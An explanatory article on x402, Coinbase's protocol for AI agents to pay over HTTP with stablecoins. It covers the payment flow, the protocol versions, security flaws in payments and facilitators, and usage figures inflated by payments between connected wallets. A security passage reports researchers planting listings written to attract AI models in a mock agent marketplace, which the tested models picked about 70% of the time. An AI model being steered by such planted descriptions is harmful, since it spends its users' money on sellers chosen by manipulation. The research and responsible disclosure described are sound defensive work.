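# x402: Coinbase's protocol for AI agents to pay over HTTP

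## What is x402, and how does a payment work?

x402 is an open protocol that lets a program pay for a web page or a piece of data within the same exchange of messages in which it asks for it. Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange, released it on 6 May 2025. In July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that a new body, the x402 Foundation, had begun work as the protocol's steward. People can pay with x402, but Coinbase designed it above all for AI agents, meaning programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. An agent researching a company might need one table of market data from a firm that its owner has never dealt with. Under x402 it can buy that table for a cent, without opening an account or handing over a card number.

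x402 is named after a status code in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and other programs use to exchange messages with web servers. Every reply from a server includes a three-digit status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for a missing page. The code 402 means "Payment Required".

x402 payments use stablecoins, which are blockchain tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Almost all of the payments use USDC, Circle's dollar stablecoin. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and much of x402's traffic runs on Base, a low-fee blockchain that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum. Funds on a blockchain sit at an address, and a wallet is the keys and software that control them. The network charges a fee, called gas, to process each transaction. Most sellers use a facilitator, a service that checks a signed payment, submits it to the blockchain and pays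 the gas.

### Why HTTP 402 lay unused

The HTTP/1.1 standard has reserved status code 402 since 1997, according to Xenarch's *What is HTTP 402 Payment Required?*. The code was meant for digital cash and very small payments, but there is no standard way of using it, according to *402 Payment Required* on MDN, a widely used reference for web developers. Some payment companies return it for any payment that fails.

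A server could always send a 402, but no standard laid down how to state a price or a payee, so the program at the other end had nothing to act on. Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic for a large number of sites, had an unusually good view of the result. In Allen, Whiteside and colleagues, in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, the company put the number of 402 replies from sites on its network to bots and crawlers at over a billion a day, and gave the missing format as one reason why they go unanswered. (Crawlers whose owners would rather not pay are presumably another.)

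Digital money that was cheap to send was also missing. *Introducing x402*, Coinbase's launch post (Reppel, Dalal and Kim, 2025), credits an earlier company, 21.co, with building micropayments on Bitcoin. Small Bitcoin payments then needed payment channels, in which two parties lock up funds on the blockchain, exchange signed updates to the balance, and record only the final balance. Opening and closing a channel was expensive.

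The Lightning network links such channels so that a payment can pass through several of them. L402, a protocol from the company Lightning Labs, combined that network with HTTP 402 years before x402 appeared. Under L402, the server's reply contains a Lightning invoice. The client pays the invoice, receives a secret number as proof, and shows the proof when it repeats its request. Under x402, the payer instead sends a signed permission to take the money, and the seller's side then collects it. x402 sellers usually charge in dollar tokens, while a Lightning invoice is in bitcoin, whose price moves.

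The payment format is not yet settled. *Payment Auth Scheme* is a September 2026 draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. It also builds on 402 but puts the server's payment demand in `WWW-Authenticate`, a header that HTTP already uses for log-ins.

### The case against cards and accounts

*x402* (Reppel, Caspers and colleagues, 2025), the whitepaper Coinbase published on launch day, argues that the usual ways of paying assume a human customer. Somebody has to register an account, enter a card number, choose a subscription, and copy out an API key, the secret string that identifies a customer to a data service. Some services also approve each new customer by hand. If an agent discovers halfway through a task that it needs a new data source, it must stop and wait for a person to do all this.

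The second complaint is about cost. The whitepaper takes the card rate to be $0.30 plus 2.9% of the price. On a call that costs $0.01, the fee is

$0.30 + 0.029 × $0.01 = $0.30029,

or about 30 times the price of the call. At this rate any sale below about 31 cents costs more in fees than it brings in, and the price has to reach about $4.23 before the fee falls to a tenth of it. The whitepaper's own examples sit far below that line: $0.005 to classify an image, $0.02 for a stock quote, $0.10 for a court ruling.

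Sellers avoid running a card for every one-cent call by selling credit in advance. A $10 top-up costs $0.59 in card fees, or about 0.06 cents per call over a thousand calls, which is tolerable. Reppel and colleagues acknowledge that businesses get by on subscriptions and bundles, but argue that these keep many potential buyers away. The fee argument is therefore strongest for a buyer who wants a few calls from each of many sellers, and weak for one who calls the same service all day. Agents may well turn out to be the first kind of buyer, but in May 2025 that was a forecast.

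The whitepaper compared the card with an x402 payment on Base, which it listed as free apart from gas of under $0.0001, with settlement in about 200 milliseconds. These are launch claims, and Coinbase's own documents differed on them. The same-day launch post put fees on chains like Base at 1 cent, which is a hundred times the whitepaper's upper limit and as much as the price of a one-cent call. Early x402 project notes gave a settlement time of two seconds, ten times the whitepaper's figure. A payment listed as free also still uses gas, which someone else pays for when the payer and the seller do not.

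### A one-cent request, step by step

Suppose an agent sends an ordinary HTTP request for a page of market data that costs $0.01. Because the request includes no payment, the seller's server replies with status 402 and a `PAYMENT-REQUIRED` header that contains the terms.

The version 2 specification of x402 fixes what goes into those terms. They open with the protocol version, the address of the resource and, if the seller likes, a description of it and an error message. Then comes a list named `accepts`, with one entry for each way of paying that the seller will take. A seller might offer USDC on Base in one entry and a token on Solana, a rival blockchain, in the next. For the market data, an entry for Base would look like this:

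| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `scheme` | `exact` | The price is fixed |
| `network` | `eip155:8453` | The payment runs on Base |
| `amount` | `10000` | The price, in the token's smallest unit |
| `asset` | Address of the USDC contract | The token the seller wants |
| `payTo` | The seller's address | Where the money goes |
| `maxTimeoutSeconds` | `60` | Longest time allowed for the payment |
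| `extra` | `USDC`, version `2` | Details that the signature needs |

Polygon's *How it works* notes that USDC has six decimal places, so an amount of 10,000 units is one cent.

The whitepaper uses different names for some of these fields, and its two descriptions of the 402 reply conflict. One calls the payee's address `payTo` and the token `asset`, while the other calls them `paymentAddress` and `assetAddress`. Both call the price `maxAmountRequired` and write it in dollars. In the second description, the seller also issues the one-time number that stops a payment from going through twice, whereas in the current specification the payer generates it. The sample reply in x402's *Payment Schemes*, part of the official documentation, matches the table above.

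The agent's software now picks an entry it can satisfy and prepares a signed authorization, which is the payer's cryptographic permission to move a stated sum to a stated address before a deadline. The AI model does not do the cryptography. A small library wrapped around the agent's HTTP client reads the 402 reply and signs with the wallet's key. The signature covers six values:

- `from`, the payer's address
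- `to`, the seller's address
- `value`, the amount
- `validAfter` and `validBefore`, the times at which the permission starts and lapses (65 seconds apart in the specification's example)
- `nonce`, a random 32-byte number, good for one use

The address of the web page is not among the six. It travels in the same message but outside this signature.

The agent then resends its original request with the authorization in a header named `PAYMENT-SIGNATURE`. Coinbase's *x402*, the introduction to the protocol's code, describes the order of the remaining steps, though sellers may change that order. First, the seller's server, or a facilitator on its behalf, checks that the signature is the payer's, that the payer holds enough USDC, that the amount, payee and times match the terms, and that a trial run of the transfer succeeds. No money moves during these checks. If they pass, the server does the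 work, in this case fetching the data.

Once the server has prepared the page, it asks the facilitator to settle the payment by submitting the transfer to the blockchain. The facilitator waits for confirmation and reports back. The server delivers the page only after the transfer is confirmed, with status 200 and a third header, `PAYMENT-RESPONSE`, a receipt containing the transaction's identifier on the blockchain. The seller therefore does the work before it has the money. An agent that already knows the price can skip the opening request and attach payment to its first message.

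### How a facilitator can move money it does not control

To transfer a token, its owner normally sends a transaction to the token's contract, the program on the blockchain that keeps the balances. The owner also pays a transaction fee, called gas, which on Base is paid in ether, Ethereum's own currency. An agent with ten dollars of USDC and no ether could not send the USDC this way.

EIP-3009, a standard for Ethereum tokens that USDC follows, removes this obstacle. It adds a function to the token's contract, `transferWithAuthorization`, that someone other than the owner can call by supplying the owner's signature. The contract works out the signer's address from the signature and checks that it matches `from`. It also checks that the current time falls between the two limits and that the payer has not used this nonce before. Then it transfers the money and marks the nonce as used, so a second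 attempt with the same authorization fails. Because nonces are random rather than sequential, an agent can have several payments in progress without any of them waiting for another.

The facilitator calls the contract, so it pays the gas. It cannot raise the amount or redirect the money, as x402's *Scheme* states, because changing any signed value would invalidate the signature and the contract would refuse the transfer. It also does not hold the funds in transit, as Cloudflare's developer documentation notes. The USDC goes directly from the payer's address to the seller's.

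A facilitator can still reject a payment. Coinbase's own service screens payments against American sanctions lists, according to Base's *Charge for an API*, and a seller needs a Coinbase API key to use it. The whitepaper's claim of "No API keys, no subscriptions, no middlemen" is roughly right for buyers. For it to be true for a seller, the seller has to run its own facilitator, which the protocol allows.

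For tokens that lack the EIP-3009 function, x402's *Exact* names Permit2, a shared contract from the trading platform Uniswap that can move almost any Ethereum-type token once the token's owner has approved the contract. That approval may take an extra transaction the first time, which is one reason to prefer USDC.

### Fixed prices and ceilings

The example so far uses the `exact` scheme, in which the payer signs for the advertised price and the seller collects that sum. This works for an article or a weather report, but not for a call to a language model, where the cost depends on how much text the model produces and so isn't known in advance.

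x402 has a scheme named `upto` for payments where the cost isn't known until the work is done. The payer signs for a maximum amount, the server does the work and adds up the cost, and the facilitator collects the actual charge. In an example from Base's guide to usage-based payments, the payer authorizes $0.10 and the seller charges $0.04. `upto` relies on Permit2, which lets the seller take less than the payer signed for, because an EIP-3009 signature fixes the exact amount. Each signature allows only one charge. If the cost is zero, no transaction is sent to the blockchain and the permission lapses.

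Payers must trust the seller more under `upto` than under `exact`, where they know the cost before signing. Under `upto` they know only the maximum and rely on the seller to meter their usage, so a dishonest seller could charge the maximum every time. The obvious defence is to keep the maximum close to the likely cost.

Both schemes put at most one transfer on the blockchain for each paid request, which becomes wasteful when an agent makes thousands of tiny calls to the same service. Newer x402 documentation describes `batch-settlement`, in which the payer deposits funds once and signs a voucher for each call, and the seller collects many vouchers together. This works much like the old payment channel but uses a cheaper blockchain.

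### What version 2 changed

Seven months after the launch, on 11 December 2025, Coinbase published a second version. The steps of a payment stayed the same, and the most visible changes were to names and to where the data sits:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's terms | Body of the 402 reply | `PAYMENT-REQUIRED` header |
| Payer's authorization | `X-PAYMENT` header | `PAYMENT-SIGNATURE` header |
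| Receipt | `X-PAYMENT-RESPONSE` header | `PAYMENT-RESPONSE` header |
| Name for Base | `base` | `eip155:8453` |
| Price field | `maxAmountRequired` | `amount` |

Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson (2025) explain in *Introducing x402 V2* that the move to headers was meant to free the body of the reply, where a seller can now put an ordinary web page for a human visitor. Version 2 dropped the `X-` prefix because web standards had already abandoned it. The longer network names follow a cross-blockchain convention, so software can tell networks apart without a private list. During the changeover, a version 2 server can accept payments from version 1 clients, according to x402's *Migration Guide*.

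Version 2 also prepared the protocol for repeat access, where a payer proves control of a wallet that has already paid instead of paying again. It let sellers choose the payee separately for each request, which a marketplace with many vendors needs. It introduced extensions, which are optional additions that don't change the core protocol. One extension lets facilitators automatically collect sellers' prices and descriptions for catalogues such as the Bazaar, Coinbase's directory where agents can look for things to buy.

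The announcement also allowed for bank transfers and cards, and the specification accepts ordinary currency codes in place of a token's address. This support is mostly theoretical so far, since every network the official documentation lists for the `exact` scheme is a blockchain.

### Payments inside tool calls

Agents do much of their work through tool calls rather than page requests. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic, lets a model call outside tools such as a search engine or a database. MCP messages have no HTTP status codes of their own, so x402 needs another place to put its payment terms.

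Coinbase's developer documentation describes how an agent pays for a tool call. The agent first calls the tool without paying. The server returns a result marked as an error, with the same terms a 402 reply would contain. The agent's software signs an authorization and repeats the call, with the payment in `_meta["x402/payment"]`, a field for extra data. The server verifies and settles the payment, then returns the tool's output with a receipt.

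The written specification, x402's *MCP Transport v2*, differs slightly here in that the server requests payment through a formal error message with the code 402. According to the package notes on Socket, a site that tracks open-source software, the standard MCP software turns such errors into plain tool results and drops the attached data, which contained the price, so x402's programmers moved the terms into the result itself.

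Cloudflare built a small x402 demonstration with a tool that squares a number for $0.01. When the tool requests payment, the agent can ask its user to approve or decline. Allen and colleagues note that a developer can set the single parameter controlling this approval to `null` if the agent should pay automatically. The protocol works the same way in either case. Its specification places budget management on the payer's side out of scope, so the payer's own software has to enforce any limit tighter than the wallet's balance.

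## Where can an x402 payment go wrong?

Most of x402's known weaknesses arise because a web server usually answers a request within milliseconds, while a blockchain transfer takes a second or more and can still fail. x402 verifies a payment before the transfer but does not lock the payer's balance, so a payer who has the money at verification may spend it elsewhere before the payment settles.

*When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with card payments, which also happen in two steps. When a shop authorizes a card, the customer's bank places a hold on the money, so the shop can count on it for a while. x402 has no hold and no bank behind the payer. It also has no chargebacks, so a payer who gets nothing for a completed payment can only ask the seller for a refund.

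A seller can deliver as soon as a payment is verified, which is faster but may leave the seller unpaid, or wait until the payment settles. In x402's standard sequence, the seller waits for settlement, but some ready-made software for sellers delivers before then.

### Five guarantees and who is to blame when they fail

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, set out five guarantees that a sound x402 payment should give:

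- The seller delivers only against a confirmed transfer from this payer to this seller.
- The transfer covers the price.
- An authorization buys only the item for which the payer signed it.
- An authorization buys one delivery, however many requests carry it.
- The seller starts costly work only once it has the money or a lock on it.

The last of these is stricter than x402's standard sequence, in which the seller does the work before settlement. Ling and colleagues derive it from earlier security research, not from any x402 document.

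Flaws in x402 payments can be grouped into three layers. A protocol flaw affects everyone who follows the specification. An SDK flaw is in the software development kit, the ready-made code that sellers install, and a different kit could avoid it under the same specification. A deployment flaw comes from how a seller or facilitator has set up its service.

| Flaw | Guarantee that breaks | Layer |
|---|---|---|
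| One payment buys a different item | Only the item signed for | Protocol |
| One payment buys several deliveries | One delivery | SDK |
| Requests cost more than the payer's allowance | Price covered, no unsecured work | Protocol |
| The seller delivers faster than it can collect | Confirmed transfer, no unsecured work | Deployment |
| The price misses hidden model reasoning | Price covered, no unsecured work | Deployment |

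### Paying for one item and receiving another

Suppose a seller offers two reports, A and B, for a cent each. An agent asks for A, receives the terms and signs an authorization to pay one cent to the seller's address. None of the six signed values identifies report A, so the authorization could just as well be used to pay for B.

If the agent attaches this signed payment to a request for B, every check succeeds because the signature is genuine, the payer has the cent, and the payee and amount match B's terms. The token contract moves the money because it has no information about which report was requested. The signature doesn't cover the item's web address, so the sender can change the address and the signature stays valid. Only the seller's own software could detect the swap.

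Ling and colleagues tried this 100 times against a seller they had set up, and it worked every time. None of the four official SDKs they audited (TypeScript, Python, Java and Go) checked this reliably. The Java SDK did compare the requested address with the one in the message, but it used the unsigned copy.

This is nearly harmless to a seller of plain data, since the seller is still paid its cent and the agent could have bought B anyway. It matters when price is not the only condition of sale. Report B might be sold out, open only to certain customers, or subject to a tighter limit on requests. In June 2026, 331 of the 868 hosts in Coinbase's catalogue had several items at the same price. Ling and colleagues treat that as a measure of exposure and do not claim that anyone has exploited the weakness.

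The proposed fix is for the payer to also sign a hash, a short fingerprint of the full request. Every SDK would have to adopt the change. The USDC contract accepts only the existing fields, so the hash would presumably need a second signature or an intermediary contract.

### One payment, several deliveries

The token contract's one-use rule protects the payer from a double charge, but it does not stop a seller from delivering twice. If several copies of one payment arrive before the transfer confirms, each can pass verification, and a seller that delivers without waiting for confirmation delivers once for each copy.

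In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) ran more than 25,000 payment requests in 48 configurations, on simulated blockchains and on Base's public test network, where the tokens have no value. They also tested four live endpoints on the test network. One received 1,000 copies of a $0.001 payment and, in the worst round, granted 248 requests for a single transfer.

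Ling and colleagues got a much milder result with real money on Coinbase's facilitator. They sent 20 copies at a time, and the seller delivered twice in 3 of 50 rounds and never more than twice in any round.

The seller can fix this by recording each payment before delivering and refusing any repeat. This removed the duplicates in Li and colleagues' tests. All of the seller's servers have to share the record, and looking it up took about 12 milliseconds per request in Ling and colleagues' version. Refusing every repeat also turns away an honest payer who retries after a dropped connection, unless the seller saves the response and sends it again.

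A payer can also be charged and receive nothing. Anyone who holds a signed EIP-3009 authorization can submit it. If a stranger sees it and submits it before the facilitator does, the money still goes to the seller, but the facilitator's own attempt fails and the seller's software treats the request as unpaid. Li and colleagues confirmed this on a live test endpoint, which took the payment and then replied with another 402. The stranger gains nothing and pays the gas fee.

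Naming the permitted facilitator in the signature would prevent it. The contract for x402's `upto` scheme, in which the payer signs for a maximum amount, already does this. Doing the same for ordinary USDC payments would require an additional contract, and the payer would have to know the facilitator in advance.

### Delivering before the money is final

A transfer that has reached the blockchain can still disappear if the network replaces its most recent blocks, an event called a reorganization. Li and colleagues simulated sellers that deliver without waiting for further blocks. With honest facilitators, up to 5.18% of deliveries went unpaid.

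That figure comes from a run in which the researchers set the chance of a reorganization at 5%, so it largely reflects that assumption. They saw no natural reorganizations on Base's test network. The simulation shows that the loss is possible, but gives little indication of how often a seller on Base would suffer it.

Waiting for more blocks reduced the measured risk to the lowest level the test could detect. Li and colleagues recommend waiting for at least three blocks for items under $1 and twelve for items over $10. Three blocks took a median of 6 seconds, which is a long wait for a one-cent call, and twelve took 25 seconds.

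In practice, settlements fail for more ordinary reasons. Wang and colleagues counted 1.86 million failed x402 transfers on Base between October and December 2025, or 1.99% of attempts, compared with 0.018% on Solana. In 56% of the Base failures, someone had already used or cancelled the authorization, and in 38.5% the payer had too little money. Only 57 senders produced all the failures from used or cancelled authorizations. They may have reused authorizations deliberately, or their software may have kept retrying. Ling and colleagues found a failure rate of only about 0.02% in the settlement records they examined, so the rate depends heavily on which transactions one counts. A seller loses a delivery to a failed transfer only if it delivers before the transfer settles.

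Sellers of AI output have a stronger reason not to wait for payment, because customers like to see text as the model writes it and the final cost is unknown until the model finishes. Ling and colleagues tested a service from Thirdweb, a blockchain software company, that charges under a form of `upto`. The payer had authorized one cent, but fifty requests arrived together and all passed verification against that same unspent cent. The service delivered text worth 4.7 cents and collected about a tenth of a cent, leaving 97.76% unpaid.

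The researchers attribute the 46 failed settlements to the exhausted allowance. But the four payments that settled totalled only a tenth of a cent, which would not exhaust a one-cent allowance, so something else probably stopped some of the others. One possible cause is a flaw they tested separately, in which the default setup accepted far more verifications per second than settlements. In a burst of 50 requests, all were answered, but the seller collected payment for only five.

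The official `upto` scheme lets each signed permission be charged only once. It doesn't lock the payer's money, though, so several permissions could add up to more than the payer's balance.

Sellers have several ways to limit the loss:

- They can hold back the text until settlement. A freeloader then gets nothing, but the seller still pays for the computing and honest customers lose the live stream.
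- They can have the payer lock the maximum in a contract beforehand. This secures the money at the cost of extra transactions and delay.
- They can collect in instalments. Charging every 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models produce text) capped the loss at $0.001 per interruption in Ling and colleagues' tests. Under the official `upto`, each instalment would need its own signature.
- They can refuse new work when the facilitator has no capacity to settle, so that an overload turns customers away instead of serving them free.

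Ling and colleagues combined instalments with limits on each session and a surcharge for hidden reasoning. None of 500 attempted attacks succeeded against this combination. The defences added 28 milliseconds to a request of about one second, cut peak throughput by 8.3% and raised the gas for each settlement by 29.5%.

### Pricing the reasoning that customers never receive

Many AI models produce hidden reasoning tokens before they answer. The model's provider bills the seller for those tokens, but the customer receives only the answer. Ling and colleagues prove that a price based on the answer alone cannot be both fair to ordinary customers and safe for the seller.

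Write *P* for the price of a given visible answer. The seller's cost for that same answer can range from *C*<sub>min</sub>, when the model reasons very little, to *C*<sub>max</sub>, when it reasons at great length. Two ratios then measure how far the price is off:

- ρ<sub>hon</sub> = *P* / *C*<sub>min</sub> is the factor by which an ordinary customer overpays.
- ρ<sub>adv</sub> = *C*<sub>max</sub> / *P* is the factor by which the most expensive request exceeds its price.

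When the two are multiplied, the price cancels out:

ρ<sub>hon</sub> × ρ<sub>adv</sub> = *C*<sub>max</sub> / *C*<sub>min</sub> ≥ 1 + Θ

Here Θ (theta) is the largest ratio of hidden to visible tokens that the model can produce for the request. The inequality is an assumption of the theorem, and it holds if hidden tokens cost as much as visible ones and the model could have given the same answer with almost no reasoning. Since the product is at least 1 + Θ, the larger of the two ratios is at least √(1 + Θ).

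If Θ = 8, an answer might cost the seller one cent at best and nine at worst. At a price of one cent, the seller loses eight cents on the worst request. At nine cents, the ordinary customer pays nine times the cost. At three cents, the ordinary customer pays three times the cost, and the worst request costs the seller three times the price. This is the best compromise because any other price would make one of these ratios larger.

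Ling and colleagues took estimates of Θ for ten models from published research, ranging from 1.2 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 14.3 for OpenAI's o3. These give a minimum gap of between 1.5 and 3.9 times. Their headline figures, from 35 to 3,213 times, are larger because they also include how far a customer can lengthen the visible answer. A seller that charges by the visible token gets paid for that extra length, but one that charges a flat fee does not. Flat fees are the norm. Ling and colleagues found up to 2,835 listed resources with a fixed price over variable computing costs, and only 12 AI services among them that used `upto`.

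The theorem covers only prices based on the visible answer. A seller that knows its own bill can still pass on the reasoning cost under `upto`, up to the signed maximum. The customer then has to trust a token count that it cannot check.

### Cached pages and planted listings

Many websites keep copies of recent responses in a cache to serve the next visitor faster. If a cache stores a paid page as though it were public, later visitors get it free. Li and colleagues put nginx, a common web server, in front of a paid page with caching on and no header forbidding it. All 1,000 unpaid requests received the page, but none did when the header `Cache-Control: no-store, private` was added. One of the live endpoints leaked paid content in the same way, and none of the three SDKs they audited added the header automatically. Adding it is the easiest remedy of all, though the seller then has to serve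 every copy itself.

A payment can also go wrong before it is made, when the agent picks a seller. Li and colleagues built an imitation of Coinbase's Bazaar whose search returned ten listings per query. They added one listing per category with a description written to attract AI models, then gave each of three models 180 queries. MiniMax-M2.7 chose the planted seller 71.8% of the time, GPT-5.3 69.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 68.8%.

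Adding more fake sellers also worked. Five with realistic descriptions together took 60.2% of the choices, against 27.5% for one. They did worst in the crowded cryptocurrency category, with 20% or less. Coinbase's real ranking may behave differently from the imitation, and an appealing description is not in itself fraud. But an x402 agent pays before it sees the goods, so a poor choice costs money at once. Li and colleagues suggest checking descriptions, limiting duplicate registrations and varying the shortlist. Much of x402's appeal is that an unknown seller can easily list a service and start selling, and each of these measures makes that harder.

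### What payment data gives away

An x402 payment message can include the item's address, a description and a reason for the purchase. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) points out that these fields may contain names, email addresses or medical details, and that they reach the facilitator as well as the seller. Usually neither has a contract with the agent's operator on handling personal data, though European privacy law may require one.

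Stantchev built a filter that masks personal data before the agent sends the payment. On 2,000 artificial payment records, it found 83% of the personal data planted in them, and 97% of what it masked was personal data (an F1 score of 0.898). It took no more than 5.73 milliseconds in 99 of 100 cases. But it caught only 55% of names, because a name inside a web address has no surrounding sentence to help identify it. The records were all in English and came from templates, so we can't tell from this test how much personal data real x402 traffic contains.

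The filter mainly protects against the facilitator, since the seller sees the address anyway when the agent requests the page. If the seller ties payments to items by matching the exact address, masking part of that address breaks the match. Ling and colleagues' fingerprint would avoid writing out the address.

### Flaws in facilitators, and the fixes so far

Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators that together handled 99% of x402 transactions. They found 49 breaches of eight security rules, at least one at every facilitator, and counted 31 vulnerabilities. They fully demonstrated six of these, including two that let a payer obtain goods free and one that put a large facilitator's own funds at risk. They had strong evidence for the other 25 but did not carry out complete attacks, to avoid harming real businesses.

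They reported the problems in January 2026 to every facilitator except one, which had no channel for such reports. By 6 February, Coinbase, PayAI and Mogami had confirmed six distinct vulnerabilities and fixed some of them. Four Pillars' *centralized responsibility is all x402 needs* describes work on the remaining issues as under way.

Coinbase had known of Ling and colleagues' first four flaws since November 2025. On 6 March 2026, x402's programmers added a temporary record that stops a facilitator from processing the same Solana payment twice within 120 seconds. A security notice followed the next day (GitLab, *GHSA-qr2g-p6q7-w82m*, 2026). It told facilitators that handle Solana payments to upgrade, but payers and most sellers did not need to do anything (Wiz, *GHSA-qr2g-p6q7-w82m*). The notice does not describe the flaw, but the dates suggest it was the one that allowed duplicate processing.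 Ling and colleagues consider the fix partial because it does not cover Base and similar networks.

Wang and colleagues found that an early version of the official SDK for Flask, a Python web framework, delivered right after verification, whether or not settlement succeeded. The version that Ling and colleagues examined had been partly repaired. It settled payments for ordinary responses but skipped settlement when the seller redirected the customer to a file stored elsewhere, a common way to deliver downloads.

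Li and colleagues sent Coinbase three reports, including one on the lack of a link between payment and item, but mention no outcome. In the current specification, the signature still does not cover the item. x402's documentation now lists two relevant extensions. One gives each payment an identifier so that a seller can recognise repeats, and the other adds signed offers and receipts, which a payer could use as evidence in a dispute. Both are optional, so a given seller may not support them.

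## Who uses x402, and how much of the traffic comes from AI agents?

Large technology and payment companies have backed x402, and the protocol has carried well over a hundred million payments. But most of those payments were between wallets that appear to be connected, and AI agents probably account for only a small share of the money in the rest.

### Announced support

Coinbase launched x402 in May 2025 with four named partners: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Circle and the blockchain project NEAR. Support then grew in steps:

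- **September 2025:** Coinbase and Cloudflare announced plans for an x402 Foundation. Google added an x402 extension to AP2, its own protocol for agent payments.
- **February 2026:** The payments company Stripe began to support x402.
- **April 2026:** The protocol moved to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects.
- **June 2026:** Coinbase and AWS brought x402 to CloudFront, the network through which AWS delivers web pages, and to AWS's web firewall, according to BanklessTimes' *Coinbase and AWS Integrate x402 to Let AI Agents Pay With Crypto* (2026).
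- **July 2026:** The x402 Foundation began work with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*.
- **August 2026:** AWS made payments generally available in Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running AI agents, as EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) reports.

Companies that join the foundation can also work on other protocols, and Stripe has helped build two other payment protocols for agents. Hodge (2026) separates the alternatives by purpose in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain tracing company TRM Labs. Google's AP2 lets a merchant check that a user authorized an agent's purchase, OpenAI and Stripe's ACP lets a user buy from a merchant inside a conversation with an AI assistant, and Stripe and Tempo's MPP lets machines pay for services such as API calls.

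MPP is the closest rival to x402. MPP settled about $25,000 across roughly 115,000 transactions in the first few weeks after its launch in mid-March 2026, according to *Agentic payments from the ground up* by Visa, which also contributed to MPP.

### How many payments?

In the most widely reported count, the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis found more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025, as Grigera Naón reports. *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) gives a more exact figure of about 138.5 million. Across all blockchains, FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) gives a total of over 165 million payments and $50 million.

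Any such count depends on a choice of filter, because the blockchain does not record which transfers belong to x402. The seller's 402 reply never reaches the blockchain. All that appears on Base is a USDC transfer with a signed EIP-3009 authorization, and other software makes such transfers too. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (a separate paper from the security study by Ling, Chen and colleagues), tried three filters on the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026:

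- All USDC transfers sent by any address that had ever submitted such an authorization came to $42.3 billion.
- All transfers with an EIP-3009 authorization came to $772 million.
- Authorized transfers submitted by a known x402 facilitator came to $44.1 million, across 136.7 million payments.

They adopted the third filter, which gives a total nearly a thousand times smaller than the first filter's. A looser filter probably also explains why Bitquery, a blockchain data company, reported $2.59 billion across five blockchains for August 2026 alone. One contract that moves tokens between blockchains accounted for 88% of that sum, but even the remaining amount, about $310 million, is far more than other researchers found in a month.

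Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, applied a filter much like the third one to a later period. The main counts compare as follows:

| Source | Period | Blockchain | Payments | Value | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | Known facilitators |
| Ling and colleagues | Same | Solana | 49.5 million | $9.0 million | Known facilitators, looser test |
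| Jin and colleagues | 30 days to early August 2026 | Base | 11.6 million | $0.64 million | Known facilitators |
| Hodge | From May 2025, published September 2026 | Base, Solana and Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | Known facilitators |
| Visa | From May 2025, published 2026 | Mostly Base | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | Visa's own adjustment |
| Chainalysis, in Ishtiaque | Launch to third quarter of 2026 | Base | 138.5 million | Not given | Not given |

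The 165 million in FintecDaily's October article is probably an older figure, since Ling and colleagues had found about 186 million payments on Base and Solana by June. Chainalysis seems to apply a stricter filter than the academic teams. Adding Jin and colleagues' one-month count to Ling and colleagues' Base total gives more than 148 million payments on Base by early August, which is higher than Chainalysis's figure for the end of September.

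The average payment fell from 32 cents in the first row of the table to 5.5 cents in Jin and colleagues' data. Payments in their month of data totaled $639,049, compared with an average of about $4.7 million per 30 days in the earlier period, although the number of payments was only about a fifth lower. According to Cryptopolitan (2026), there were 8.7 million transfers in the week of 17 August 2026, the highest weekly count of the year, but they were worth only $367,950.

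Part of the early money came from a craze for new tokens in late 2025. According to Hodge, much of the volume in those months looked like the minting of meme tokens, which people buy mainly to bet on the price. The data platform Dune counted $3.9 million across 3.6 million transactions on Ethereum-type blockchains in one month of the surge, with a peak above $800,000 a day. Speculators' payments are real, but minting a token is very different from an agent buying market data.

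The protocol's own website, x402.org, listed a 30-day total of $24.24 million across 72.41 million transactions, and Particle.news' *Coinbase's x402 Tops 100 Million Transactions on Base* repeated it. The venture capital firm a16z and the data company Allium corrected a 30-day figure of $24 million to $1.6 million.

### Payments between connected wallets

Inflating x402's transaction count costs little, because the facilitator normally pays the gas and someone who sends a cent from one of their wallets to another still has the cent. Nothing on the blockchain shows that the same person owns both wallets.

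To identify faked payments, Ling and colleagues mainly checked whether the money reaches anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. They relied on this test because the signs of faked trading in other markets (automation, regular timing and identical amounts) are of little use here. A genuine AI agent also buys automatically, around the clock and often at a fixed price.

To find these groups, they traced where each wallet's money came from. They put wallets in the same cluster if one unusual source had funded them, often with identical sums, or if a batch of addresses ended in the same custom characters. They did not link wallets through exchanges, where thousands of unrelated customers draw money from the same address. They then sorted every payment on Base into one of three categories:

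| Category | Test | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or no money ever leaves the cluster | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and payee are in the same cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed | The payee is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer has no known cluster | 15.02% | 29.09% |

Nearly all the fictitious payments came from three wallets in November 2025. They made 27.1 million payments to themselves and then all stopped within the same two seconds on 28 November.

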